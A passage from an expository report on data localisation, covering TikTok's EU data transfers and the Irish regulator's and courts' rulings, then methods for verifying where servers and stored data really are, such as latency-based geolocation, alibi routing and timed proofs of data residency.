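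NCC Group found that TikTok's European privacy policy covered all the data the app collected, although sometimes only under a broad heading such as "Technical Information". It also found that the app collected only approximate location, even when an iPhone user had allowed precise location. The endpoints were in Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, with none in China.

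This list contains only first destinations. When a phone sends a video to a server in Ireland, the proxy records a connection to Ireland. If the Irish server then copies the video to another country, it opens a new connection that doesn't pass through the phone or the proxy. TikTok described such a route to the Irish regulator in 2021. Videos from European users went first to "edge data centres" in Europe, which made uploading faster, and then to Virginia for storage. Someone running NCC Group's test that year could have recorded a European endpoint for a video that TikTok was storing in Virginia.

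The test was still worth doing because it would probably have caught an app that secretly sent data straight to a server in China, at least if the app treated the test accounts like any others. But it could not reveal later copying between servers or remote access, in which data travels from a server to an employee's computer. The missing Chinese endpoint therefore doesn't show that no data reached China, since one would expect the same result if a server in Europe copied all of it there overnight.

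### The data that was in China

NCC Group's summary is dated 13 February 2025. On 19 February, TikTok's Irish company learned that some European users' data was being stored in China. Engineers elsewhere in TikTok's corporate group may have known earlier.

Two days later the Irish regulator sent its draft decision to the other European regulators, who had four weeks to object. The draft relied on TikTok's repeated statements that it stored no European data in China. On 21 March, the last day for objections, TikTok told the Irish regulator that some of its earlier statements would need correcting but gave no details. By its own account, it moved the data to Singapore the same day and permanently deleted it in China on 26 March. It explained the problem to the regulator on 9 April and later added that the data had been on two types of database.

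TikTok said that this had happened in "limited cases" and that its investigation had been prompt and extensive. Its explanation came seven weeks after the discovery. By then the copy in China had been gone for two weeks, so the regulator could not inspect it in place, and the other regulators had finished reviewing a draft that relied on a false statement. A company may well need several weeks to establish what went wrong, and it would have been odd to leave the data in China in the meantime.

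The discovery also damaged TikTok's legal argument. TikTok had said that Chinese authorities could not demand the data because it was not stored in China. Even if TikTok's reading of Chinese law is correct, that argument does not apply to the data found on servers in China.

The regulator adopted its decision on 30 April without ruling on the storage, because neither its draft nor the other regulators' review had covered it. The decision concerns only remote access between July 2020 and May 2023. The Data Protection Commission (2025) announced on 2 May that TikTok had to bring its processing into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend the transfers.

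In July 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into the storage. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025), the inquiry will examine whether those transfers were lawful and whether TikTok met its duties to be accountable, to be transparent and to cooperate with the regulator. The duty to cooperate may allow the regulator to treat TikTok's incorrect evidence as a separate breach.

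TikTok presents the discovery as a success for Project Clover. In a statement quoted in Dawn's *EU fines TikTok $600m over 'China data transfer'* (2025), it said that Clover had uncovered "a technical issue" and that it had promptly told the regulator. It also said there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had received the data or that anyone had seen it without authorisation. TikTok objected to the fine, saying the decision mostly concerned a period before Clover was in place. It also complained that the regulator had singled it out for using the same contractual clauses as thousands of other companies and had not properly considered Clover's safeguards, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*.

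The complaint about the clauses seems weak, because the regulator objected to TikTok's failure to show that the clauses worked for China, not to the clauses themselves. TikTok itself had found China's laws inadequate. The complaint about Clover did better in court.

### The High Court's judgment

TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy of the Irish High Court put the suspension order on hold until he had decided the appeal. TikTok had strong evidence that the suspension would cost it heavily, but "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain", he wrote in a passage quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court*. This is a drawback of finding a breach through gaps in an assessment. The regulator had shown that TikTok could not prove the data was safe, but not that the data was in danger, and that difference matters when a court weighs harms. In April 2026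 the Supreme Court agreed that the transfers could continue during the appeal, RTÉ reported.

Mulcahy decided the main questions on 3 June 2026 in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (2026) ([2026] IEHC 347). The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) describes the reasoning. TikTok argued that a company only has to satisfy itself that the data has adequate protection. Mulcahy rejected this as unworkable. He reasoned that if a company must carry out an assessment before it transfers data, the assessment must be adequate, and a regulator may examine whether it "in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". The regulator can find a breach based on a gap in the company's assessment, without independently studying the foreign country's law.

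Mulcahy therefore upheld both findings of infringement, including the one about the privacy policy. An Irish ruling on the GDPR does not bind anyone in the Scottish dispute, which falls under a separate British statute. But it suggests that a customer gains little from a clause like the one Microsoft offered, which confirms that the company has completed a transfer risk assessment, because a completed assessment may prove nothing.

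Mulcahy set aside the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them because he found it had made two mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, which TikTok submitted in March 2025, after the draft decision had gone out. It had also concluded, without stating its basis, that Clover's pseudonymisation and other privacy measures did not justify a different response. Either mistake might have affected the orders, though neither affected the infringement findings.

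So the company does not bear the entire burden of proof. A regulator can find a breach by pointing to a gap, but when it decides what the company must now do, it must consider the company's evidence about its current safeguards and give reasons for its decision. Work such as NCC Group's could matter a great deal at that stage. The regulator could still find Clover inadequate, for instance because pseudonymised data can sometimes be traced back to a person.

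The transfers may continue in the meantime. Halpin reported for Reuters on 30 June 2026 (*Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*) that the regulator would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions. The regulator appears not to have published a decision yet in its inquiry into storage in China.

The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* reported that the June ruling left the €530 million fine in place and that the court had yet to hear TikTok's challenge to the amount. Mulcahy delivered a further judgment on the fines, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026), on 30 June, so the €530 million figure may not be final.

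TikTok has also disputed the regulator's power to impose such fines. According to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025), it argues that fines this severe are in effect criminal penalties. If a court agreed, the duty to demonstrate might become a much weaker basis for large fines, because a criminal defendant does not normally have to prove innocence.

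### Who found the data

TikTok found the misplaced data itself and credits Project Clover with the discovery. NCC Group may therefore have played a part, but a TikTok engineer or an automatic check could equally have found the data. TikTok also had a motive to credit Clover, because it was then defending the project before the regulator.

Since 2021, the regulator had been asking where the data was, and TikTok had always given the same answer. The regulator's legal powers helped it punish the remote access TikTok admitted to, but didn't help it find the storage that the company denied. Reading the transfer assessments more closely would probably not have helped, because a thorough, well-argued assessment can still start from a false premise. The inquiry may have helped indirectly, since TikTok developed Clover during the inquiry, and a company that has to defend its statements to a regulator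 has a reason to check them.

Certificates did not help either, although TikTok's assessments listed ISO 27001 certificates for the group companies that ran its servers in Singapore and the United States.

NCC Group had the best chance of any outsider of finding the copy, because it could follow data beyond the first server. But its published duties centre on the gateways and the enclave. To establish that the data was stored only where TikTok said, it would also have had to search ByteDance's databases in China.

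That leaves the company's own checks, which can catch honest mistakes but depend on the company to report them. A dishonest company that found the same databases could have moved the data to Singapore, deleted the Chinese copy and said nothing. Nothing in the public record suggests that the regulator would have noticed. Outsiders also can't judge from this case how often data ends up in the wrong country, because they hear only about mistakes that a company finds and discloses.

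The regulator therefore faces an awkward choice over the penalty for the misplaced data. If a company that stays silent has a 5% chance of being caught and fined €500 million, silence costs it €25 million on average, so confessing is cheaper only if the fine for a confessed mistake is lower than that. A heavy fine in the new inquiry could lead the next company to keep quiet, while a light one would make it cheap to give a regulator wrong evidence for more than three years. The regulator could ease the problem by making detection more likely, for example by protecting whistleblowers or finding a way to test the storage claim without relying on the company's answer.

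## Locating a server by the delay of its replies

The limit that round-trip time sets on a machine's distance follows from a short calculation. The measurement starts from a landmark, a machine at a known position. The landmark sends a short message to the server and records the round-trip time *t*. If signals travel at speed *v*, the message and the reply together covered at most *v* × *t*. Each of the two trips was at least as long as the straight-line distance *d* between the machines, so 2*d* is at most *v* × *t*, or

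*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

When *v* is 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space, a server that replies after 1 ms is within 100 km of the landmark, and one that replies after 4 ms is within 400 km. On a map, this limit is a circle around the landmark. The server is usually well inside the circle because cables wind and equipment takes time to forward messages.

A circle shows which jurisdiction a server is in only if no border crosses it. IPinfo, a company that sells location data for internet addresses, timed servers that five VPN companies listed under the Bahamas. (A VPN sends a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites see the server's location instead of the customer's.) *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, by Dowling, Martins and Donnini, reports that four of the five answered a machine in Miami within 0.42 ms, so they were at most 42 km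 from it. The nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km from Miami, so those servers were in Florida.

Another server, which NordVPN labelled as being in Mogadishu, replied to a machine in Nice in 0.33 ms. That puts it within 33 km of Nice, thousands of kilometres from Somalia. IPinfo lists the server as French, which is probably right, but the measurement doesn't prove it because Monaco and a strip of the Italian coast are also within 33 km.

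An honest provider with a data centre near a border may be unable to pass such a test. Suppose the data centre is 30 km inside the border and the landmark is 20 km further inland. The circle stays inside the country only if its radius is under 50 km, so the reply must arrive within 0.5 ms. The signal needs 0.2 ms to cover the 40 km there and back, which leaves 0.3 ms for bends in the cable and the equipment. In a cloud test reported in *D-GATE* (2023), a round trip between two neighbouring data centres in Paris took 0.668 ms, which gives a radius of 67 km. IPinfo's fastest replies suggest that good connections can do better, but the margin is small.

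Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the server must be inside all of their circles. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark, which has to be roughly in Belgium. Repeating each measurement also helps, because congestion can only add time, so the shortest reply gives the smallest circle. *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of where organisations use their internet addresses, sent three messages from each of 20 landmarks, took the shortest times and listed every country that was physically possible.

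### What a provider can fake

Since a provider can add delay but can't remove it, a quick reply is strong evidence that a machine is close, while a slow reply proves very little.

Suppose a provider claims that a server is in Paris when it is really in Virginia, about 6,300 km away. Normally, a landmark in Virginia would expose this by getting a reply in about a millisecond. If the provider delays its replies to American landmarks long enough, no measurement will contradict the claim. But the provider can't get a reply from Virginia to a landmark in Paris in less than 63 ms. Added delay can therefore fool a verifier who accepts any claim the measurements don't contradict, but not one who requires a quick reply to a landmark near the declared location. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the GDPR did with TikTok, and seems fair as long as a landmark is close enough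 for an honest provider to pass.

The server's reply must also depend on the content of the landmark's message. A server that can predict the message can reply before it arrives, which makes the round trip look too short. Weinberg and colleagues mention earlier research that shifted a server's apparent location this way by manipulating ordinary pings, the simple messages that most of these tests use to check whether a server responds. Putting an unpredictable number in each message and requiring the server to return it prevents this. In *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) describe Server Location Verification, a method they designed for cases where a server's operator has a motive to lie about its location.

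The recorded locations of landmarks can also be wrong. Most of these studies use RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small, volunteer-run measuring devices called probes and sturdier machines called anchors. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of the probes are listed in the wrong place, with the errors concentrated in regions that have few probes, such as southern Africa. A dishonest provider could also host a landmark and lie about its location. A verifier with a lot at stake should probably set up its own landmarks.

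The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals in air and light in hollow-core fibre, a newer cable with an air-filled centre, travel almost as fast as light in empty space. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, considered hollow-core fibre not yet usable over long distances. A verifier who doesn't want to rely on that judgement can allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100 km. The radius of the 4 ms circle then grows from 400 km to 600 km. The "Bahamian" servers near Miami still fail the check, because 0.42 ms allows only 63 km.

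### Turning delay into a likely distance

The delay of a reply shows that the server must lie within a certain circle, but that circle is often too large to be useful. A reply after 20 ms could come from anywhere within 2,000 km, which from Paris includes most of Europe. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a server's probable distance from how fast messages usually travel.

Cho and colleagues, for instance, looked at every pair of RIPE Atlas anchors and found a top speed of 153 km per millisecond. Constraint-based geolocation (CBG), a method from 2004, sets a separate limit for each landmark, based on the fastest trips between it and other landmarks. For one anchor in Weinberg and colleagues' data, the limit was 93.5 km per millisecond, which shrinks the circle to less than half its strict width. Octant, a later method, also assumes a minimum distance for each delay, so it draws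 a ring instead of a circle. Spotter, an even later method, assigns a probability to each distance.

All these methods assume that the new server's connection resembles those researchers have already measured. Weinberg and colleagues tested the methods on the computers of 190 people around the world who had given their locations. CBG's predicted area contained the true location for 90% of the computers, compared with only about half for a simplified version of Octant. Spotter's predictions were off by more than 10,000 km half of the time. The more elaborate methods probably did worse because messages often wait in queues or take detours, and these methods treat the extra time as if it reflected distance.

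Estimates are also easier to cheat than the strict bound. If a method treats a longer delay as a sign of greater distance, a provider can make its server seem farther away by adding delay. It can also make the server seem closer by using dark fibre, a private cable that may be straighter and faster than the public internet. In the *D-GATE* test, a round trip between Paris and Madrid, 1,052 km apart, took 18.5 ms, although fibre would allow 10.5 ms. A verifier who treated that connection as typical would assume about 57 km per millisecond of round trip. If a provider had a private line that made the trip in 11 ms, the verifier would place a server in Madrid about 625 km from Paris. The strict bound would still be correct, because it only places the server within 1,100 km of Paris.

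### GeoFINDR

*GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) presents a tool for estimating location that cloud customers run inside a rented virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on the provider's hardware. The tool runs inside because a test from outside may reach only the entry point to the provider's network. Ider and Laurent consider it pointless to locate stored data, since clouds keep several copies, so they look for the machine that decrypts and processes it.

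GeoFINDR starts from the location the provider declares. It finds the RIPE Atlas anchors within a set distance of that point and picks around 16 that are far apart, since anchors close together give much the same information. The virtual machine then pings each of them.

GeoFINDR next compares delays with one another instead of using a formula to convert them into distances. RIPE Atlas anchors constantly measure the delays between one another, and the results are public. Suppose the virtual machine gets a reply from an anchor in Lyon after 30 ms. GeoFINDR lists the other anchors whose delay to Lyon is also about 30 ms, within a margin such as 35%. It makes such a list for each of the 16 anchors and keeps the anchors that appear on the most lists. These are probably near the virtual machine, since their delays are much like its own.

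The virtual machine then also pings these similar anchors. Using the delays as weights, GeoFINDR calculates the central point whose distances to the anchors best match the proportions of the delays. This gives an answer even when the circles around the anchors have no point in common. If the answer is more than 100 km from the starting point, GeoFINDR repeats the procedure from the new location.

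Ider and Laurent compare delays in this way because they could not reliably convert them into distances. For one landmark in their data, a delay of about 20 ms corresponded to distances from 250 to 1,100 km.

The researchers tested GeoFINDR on one computer, which stood in for the virtual machine, at their campus in Evry, 25 km south of Paris. They gave it 24 declared positions in turn, one true and 23 false, with the false ones ranging from Paris to Melbourne. Its estimate was 22.1 km from the real position when the declaration was true and 22.4 km away on average when it was false. In their comparison with earlier methods, CBDG had a median error of 166 km, Splitter an average of 139 km and IGOD an average of 88.5 km. VLOC, which also runs inside the virtual machine, had an error of 150 km at best.

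These figures come from tests on different machines and landmarks, so they don't show how much better GeoFINDR is. GeoFINDR's figure comes from one machine near a dense cluster of landmarks. The errors hardly varied and were close to the distance between Evry and Paris, so GeoFINDR was probably placing the machine in or near Paris every time. That is accurate enough to tell France from Germany in this case, but a customer with a server in Strasbourg can't assume the same accuracy.

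Ider and Laurent also repeated the test without the landmarks around Paris, which left the nearest ones in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away. The average error for the false declarations rose to 164 km, but GeoFINDR could still expose most of them because the false positions were on average 3,400 km from the real one. For the true declaration, the estimate was off by 304 km. Ider and Laurent treat a declaration as false if it is further from the estimate than the tolerance, 100 km in this test, so an honest provider would have failed.

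GeoFINDR is meant to work against a dishonest provider with full control of its hardware, but in the experiment only the declared positions were false, and nobody interfered with the measurements. The paper leaves dark fibre, VPN tunnels and tampering to future work. Running the test inside the cloud is also a problem because the provider's software supplies the virtual machine's clock and carries its messages, so a determined provider could make delays look shorter as well as longer. GeoFINDR should be useful for catching a misconfigured server, or a provider that moves work somewhere cheaper and doesn't bother to hide it. A landmark outside the cloud that keeps its own time is much safer against a provider that expects the test.

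### Testing advertised locations

VPN companies have made many false claims about where their servers are, which researchers can test. Weinberg, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious when he visited a gambling website through a server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia and didn't get the notice that gambling is prohibited there. The server was in a German data centre, according to the university.

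He and his colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies, which claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. They used a more cautious version of CBG whose predicted area had included the true location of every test computer. They called a claim credible if the whole area was inside the advertised country, false if none of it was, and uncertain if only part of it was. Where they could, they settled uncertain cases with other evidence. For example, one area covered parts of Chile and Argentina, but the only known data centres in it were in Chile. They found 989 credible claims, 642 uncertain ones and 638 false ones. For 401 of the false claims, the server wasn't on the advertised continent. Many of these servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany and the Netherlands.

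Later tests had similar results. *ICLab* (2019), which describes a platform for monitoring internet censorship, rejected any server whose advertised location would require a message to travel faster than 153 km per millisecond. It could confirm only 55 of the 216 countries advertised by the VPN companies it tested. This speed limit is stricter than physics requires, so some of the rejected servers may have been where the companies said. IPinfo examined about 150,000 addresses from 20 VPN companies and found that 17 of the companies had traffic leaving from a different country than they claimed. IPinfo sells measured locations, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone can repeat the timings it publishes. Some VPN companies also openly label such servers as virtual locations, so a mismatch is not always deceptive.

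Looking up a server's IP address in a commercial location database is much easier than timing its replies, but the database may just repeat the provider's own claim about where the server is. Weinberg and colleagues found that five such databases matched the locations VPN companies claimed more often than the team's own measurements did, and they suspected that the companies had influenced the databases.

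Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, checked two location databases, MaxMind and IPinfo, against the strict bound. They set up 42 landmarks in 29 countries, waited for the automated scanners that constantly probe the internet, and timed the scanners' replies instead of sending pings. Of the 113,655 addresses they could test, at least one database put 6,852, or 6%, in a place that the speed of light ruled out. MaxMind misplaced 6,175 of these and IPinfo 1,210, with some overlap. About 41% of the addresses with impossible locations never answered ordinary pings, so a ping test would have missed them.

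Ye and colleagues were much better at refuting claimed locations than at finding the real ones. One landmark is enough to refute a claim. But when an address had contacted only three or four landmarks, the typical area where it could be was as large as a circle with a radius of 7,442 km. With 20 or more landmarks, the radius fell to 427 km, which is still too large to identify the country in most of Europe.

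False locations seem to be much rarer when companies have a reason to keep servers near their users. For *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025), Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues loaded popular websites from more than 1,000 networks in 19 EU countries in 2022. On average, 2.3% of the servers that answered users in each country were in places that the European Commission had not found to protect data adequately. The figure ranged from 0.1% in Belgium to 4.6% in Poland. The United States was one of these places at the time, so some of these cases might be lawful today.

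They started with a location database and then removed doubtful cases. In 8,214 of 9,592 measurements, they dropped a server that the database had placed in such a country because it answered too quickly to be likely to be there. They based this on typical delays, so the remaining locations are likely but not proven. They think the low figure comes mostly from companies placing servers close to users for speed, which keeps data in Europe even if nobody considers the law. A cloud provider has the same incentive for a website, but not for backups, because no user is waiting for them to load.

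### Relays

All these tests locate the machine that replies, which may not be the one that processes customers' requests. A provider can put a small server in Paris that answers pings itself but forwards customers' requests to Virginia. Providers often have an innocent reason for this, such as the faster uploads that TikTok got from its edge data centres. If the Paris server answers a nearby landmark in 1 ms, the verifier can correctly conclude that a machine is within 100 km of the landmark, but the test doesn't reveal that requests are forwarded to Virginia.

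The verifier can detect a relay by asking for something that the front machine can't produce itself, such as a signature from a key inside one particular chip or a random piece of the customer's file. The front machine then has to fetch the answer, which adds to the round-trip time. In the *D-GATE* test, a round trip between Paris and Northern Virginia took 76.6 ms, and it can't take less than about 63 ms in fibre, so the relay fails if the verifier requires an answer within 5 ms. A front machine that has its own copy of the file would still pass the file test, even if there were another copy in Virginia.

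Timing can reveal that several machines share one internet address. Large services often use this arrangement, called anycast, which sends a message to different machines depending on where it comes from. If landmarks in Paris and Tokyo both get a reply from the same address within 1 ms, at least two machines must be using that address. A verifier who measured only from Paris would miss the one in Tokyo.

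VPN servers pose a different problem because the relay is the machine that the verifier wants to locate. About 90% of the servers in Weinberg and colleagues' study ignored pings, so the researchers sent messages through each server to the landmarks and subtracted the travel time between their own computer and the server. A dishonest server could distort the result in either direction. For example, if it slowed down only the part that the researchers subtract, the rest would look shorter than it was, and the strict bound would no longer hold. Weinberg and colleagues thought that VPN companies had no particular reason to do this yet, but might if such tests became common.

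### Showing that a message avoided a region

Levin, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Alibi Routing*, use the same bound to try to show that a message and its reply stayed out of a region the user has forbidden, perhaps because its government censors or records traffic. This is close to the network-path claim in the Scottish dispute.

The sender *s* passes the message through a relay *r*, far from the forbidden region *F*, on its way to the destination *d*. The relay adds a code that only it could have made, which proves that the message went through it. The sender then compares the round-trip time to the relay, *R*(*s*, *r*), with the shortest possible time for a trip that also goes through some point *f* in the region:

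(1 + δ) × *R*(*s*, *r*) < min over *f* in *F* of [*R*(*s*, *f*) + *R*(*f*, *r*)].

The sender calculates the right-hand side from a map and the speed of light in fibre, so it needs no measurements from inside the region. The number δ is a safety margin. The leg from the relay to the destination has to pass the same test. If both legs pass, the relay serves as an alibi, because the message couldn't have gone through both the relay and the forbidden region in the time available.

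Suppose the relay is 1,000 km away and the shortest route to it through the forbidden region is 3,000 km. Going through the region in both directions would take at least 30 ms. Going through it in only one direction would take at least 20 ms, 15 ms for the detour and 5 ms for the direct trip. If the reply arrives after 14 ms, neither the request nor the reply can have passed through the region. The formula always excludes a detour in one direction when δ = 1, because the reply then has to arrive in less than half the minimum time for a detour in both directions, but it doesn't always do so when δ is small.

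Levin and colleagues tried this in simulations and on 370 real machines. In a simulation with 20,000 machines and δ = 1, about 10% of sender-destination pairs had no possible relay for avoiding China and 22% had none for avoiding the United States, usually because the sender or the destination was too close to the region. A German customer who wants proof that messages to a data centre across town never entered France might get it fairly easily in Berlin but find it impossible to get in Kehl, which faces Strasbourg across the Rhine.

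The proof covers one message and its reply. Levin and colleagues point out that a machine along the route could still copy the message and send the copy into the forbidden region later, so they recommend encryption. Stored data is harder to check this way, because a detour can be detected only if someone is waiting for a reply. A provider can copy a file abroad overnight without slowing any reply that a landmark measures.

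## Testing whether a file is stored at the claimed site

A verifier can expose a relay by asking for random pieces of the customer's file. Cryptographers first designed such requests to check whether a storage company had lost or deleted data. Researchers later timed the answers to learn where the data was.

### Proofs of retrievability

Suppose a hospital plans to upload a 2 GB archive and delete its own copy. Before uploading, it could compute a fingerprint of the archive combined with a secret number. Months later it would reveal the number, and the provider would need the whole archive to compute the same fingerprint. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts from this idea but finds it too demanding, because the provider has to read the entire archive for every check and the hospital needs a new secret number and fingerprint each time.

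Asking for a few random blocks takes much less work but can miss small losses. The archive contains about 134 million blocks of 16 bytes. If one is missing, 1,000 random checks have about a 1 in 134,000 chance of detecting the loss, and a single missing block can make a compressed file unreadable.

Juels and Kaliski therefore make small losses harmless. The hospital splits the archive into groups of 223 blocks and uses an error-correcting code to add 32 redundant blocks to each group. It can then rebuild a group if up to 16 of its 255 blocks are wrong. Next it encrypts the blocks and shuffles them all into a secret order. In one version of the scheme, it also attaches tags, short codes that depend on the contents of the blocks, their position and a secret key.

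The hospital now has to keep only its keys. To run a check, it names random positions, and the provider returns the blocks there with their tags. The provider can't invent a block without the key, and it can't substitute another block it still has, because the tag depends on the position.

To destroy any part of the archive permanently, the provider has to damage at least 17 blocks in one group. If it knew which blocks belonged together, it could delete a single group of 255 blocks, and 1,000 random checks would detect the loss only about 0.17% of the time. Because the shuffling hides the groups, the provider has to damage a sizeable share of all the blocks before any group is likely to fail, and random checks are good at detecting damage on that scale.

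Juels and Kaliski give an example that uses secret check blocks hidden in the file instead of tags. If the provider damages 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the file becomes unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000. Yet a round of 1,000 checks detects the damage at least 71.3% of the time, and 12 such rounds miss it less than once in a million. The ordinary sampling formula would give 99.3% for one round, but the lower figure allows for a provider that still returns damaged blocks correctly up to three-quarters of the time. The encoding takes about 15% more storage.

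*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes a related method that also samples random blocks. In its basic form, the method shows only that most of the file is there. Shacham and Waters (2008) consider this too weak in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, since few customers would accept losing 10% of a file of accounts.

Shacham and Waters also found a way to shorten the provider's answer. The owner gives each block *m*ᵢ the tag σᵢ = *f*(*i*) + α*m*ᵢ, where α is a secret number and *f*(*i*) is a random-looking number that only someone with the key can compute. The verifier names some positions and gives each a random weight νᵢ. The provider returns just two sums, μ = Σνᵢ*m*ᵢ and σ = Σνᵢσᵢ, and the verifier accepts if

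σ = αμ + Σνᵢ*f*(*i*).

With typical settings the answer takes 20 bytes, however many blocks the verifier names.

A provider can pass any of these tests with the file stored in any country. Juels and Kaliski came close to a location test when they suggested counting a block as lost if it doesn't arrive within an agreed time. They wanted to catch companies that charge for fast disks and quietly move files to slower storage.

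### Timing each block

*Proofs of Data Residency* (Dang, Purwanto and Chang, 2017) uses a time limit to test whether a file's blocks are stored on a particular server. If the provider has moved the file to a distant store, the server must fetch each block from there before it can answer, so the answer arrives late. The paper defines "data residency" narrowly, to mean that the customer could rebuild the file from that server's drives. The verifier has to locate the server separately, for instance by measuring the delay of its replies.

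Dang and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could make up the lost time in two obvious designs. They first timed the short proofs of Shacham and Waters, which require the server to add up hundreds of blocks. A cheating provider that split the addition among three remote servers could answer faster than an honest provider using one server. So in the final design, the server only reads and sends data and does no computation.

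The verifier then tried requesting up to 160 blocks at once. The cheating provider spread the file over five remote servers and fetched from all of them in parallel, which again made up for the distance. In the final design, the verifier therefore requests one block at a time and waits for each answer before requesting the next.

Each block is only 64 bytes so that it usually fits inside one of the hard disk's 512-byte sectors. A larger block may straddle two sectors, which can force the disk to search twice. With blocks of 128 bytes or more, some reads at the claimed site took 19 ms or longer, about as long as a fetch from the distant store.

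Small blocks need small tags, since a conventional 20-byte tag would take up nearly a third of each block. Dang and colleagues use 16-bit tags, which gives a guess a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. Tags this short would be unsafe if the provider could keep guessing, but a single wrong tag ends the audit and the provider fails. The verifier tolerates a few late answers if their tags are correct.

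The verifier can run the test across the network or from an enclave, a protected area inside the server's own processor that the provider can't tamper with. The enclave avoids most of the network noise. Dang and colleagues give these error rates for 300 challenges and 24% extra storage, of which 21% is redundancy and 3% is tags:

| | Across the network | From an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer from a local disk | 24 to 30 ms, depending on block size | 13 ms |
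| Average answer from a distant store | 31 ms | 20 ms |
| False acceptance | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| False rejection | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻²² |

False acceptance means that a provider passes although its local drives no longer hold enough to rebuild the file. With 21% redundancy, the provider reaches that point only after moving about 17% of the blocks elsewhere, so roughly 52 of the 300 challenges involve a remote block. To pass, it would have to fetch the block in time or guess the answer correctly in nearly all of those challenges. False rejection means that an honest provider fails.

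Dang and colleagues calculated these rates from measured delays, assuming that each answer is late independently of the others. Late answers tend to cluster on real networks, so a figure like 2.6 × 10⁻²² is a poor guide to how often an honest provider would fail in practice. The rates also depend heavily on the settings. Elsewhere in the paper, with eight late answers allowed, the network version wrongly rejects an honest provider 0.05% of the time with 200 challenges and 3.7% of the time with 400.

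The distant stores were 6.5 ms away, which in fibre could be up to 650 km. A store 50 km away, across a border, might add only 0.5 ms, less than the ordinary variation in response time of a disk at the claimed site. Averaging 300 responses could reveal this delay, but only if the verifier knew precisely how fast the disk at the claimed site should respond.

### Flash drives and cloud storage

The experiments used ordinary PCs with spinning hard disks, which took about 13 ms to find a block. Dang and colleagues conceded that the test fails if a provider claims to use hard disks but keeps the file on distant flash drives with a fast connection. They thought it reasonable to assume that providers would use the same class of drive at both sites.

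That assumption is hard to defend now that flash is common in data centres. A flash drive typically finds a small block in about a tenth of a millisecond. If a private line between Paris and Madrid makes the round trip in 11 ms, a server in Paris could fetch blocks from flash in Madrid faster than from a local hard disk.

Flash can also help the verifier if the honest provider uses it too. The verifier can then set a response-time limit well below a millisecond, which a store 100 km away would exceed because the distance adds at least 1 ms. But the verifier must be in an enclave or very close by, and must know what hardware the provider uses.

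*GoAT* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for flash storage that needs no verifier nearby. The provider requests the time from a public server that digitally signs its replies, and the signature determines which blocks the provider has to read. The provider then computes a commitment to those blocks and sends it to the same server with a second time request. The gap between the two signed times limits how far from the server the blocks can have been, and anyone can check the signatures later.

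The method works but is imprecise. *GoAT* reports a trial of more than a week with Amazon machines in Virginia and London. The smallest circle it could confirm had a radius of 1,187 km, even though the time server was only 46 km from the provider. The provider had up to 11.9 ms to finish: 1.4 ms for the distance, 5 ms for starting the connection, 3.5 ms for processing and 2 ms for reading the blocks and computing the commitment. At 100 km per millisecond, those allowances account for nearly all of the radius. In London the best radius was 1,638 km, which is small enough to show that a backup is in Europe but not that it is in the UK. Tighter allowances would shrink the circle but reject more honest providers.

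Large clouds also tend to keep storage and computing on separate machines, and may spread one file over several buildings. An honest provider then needs extra time for its internal network, and each extra millisecond allowed lets a dishonest one store the file up to 100 km further away. Caching (keeping recently used data in fast memory) makes the time limit harder to set. In the *GoAT* measurements, reading the blocks and computing the commitment took about 1 ms for files up to 16 GB and about 4 ms for files of 64 GB or more, which were too big for the cache to help. A limit that suits the larger files would give a provider about 3 ms to spare on the smaller ones.

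With small files, a provider could also cheat by copying the data into fast memory during the test. Eight late answers from a distant store take about 0.16 seconds, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry 2 GB in that time. If the distant drives could keep up, the provider could copy the hospital's whole archive when the first challenge arrived and answer the rest from memory. Dang and colleagues treat caching as negligible because random challenges rarely repeat, but that reasoning doesn't cover a provider that copies the whole archive.

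Maram and colleagues argue that a provider would find it unprofitable to keep a file elsewhere and fetch it for each test. At Amazon's prices, storing 1 TB earned at most $0.02 per half hour, while transferring 1 TB cost at least $20. With a test every half hour, a provider that fetched even a thousandth of the file each time would spend all its storage revenue on transfers. The argument is convincing for a small company that rents its network connections, but much less so for a large cloud provider that owns its cables.

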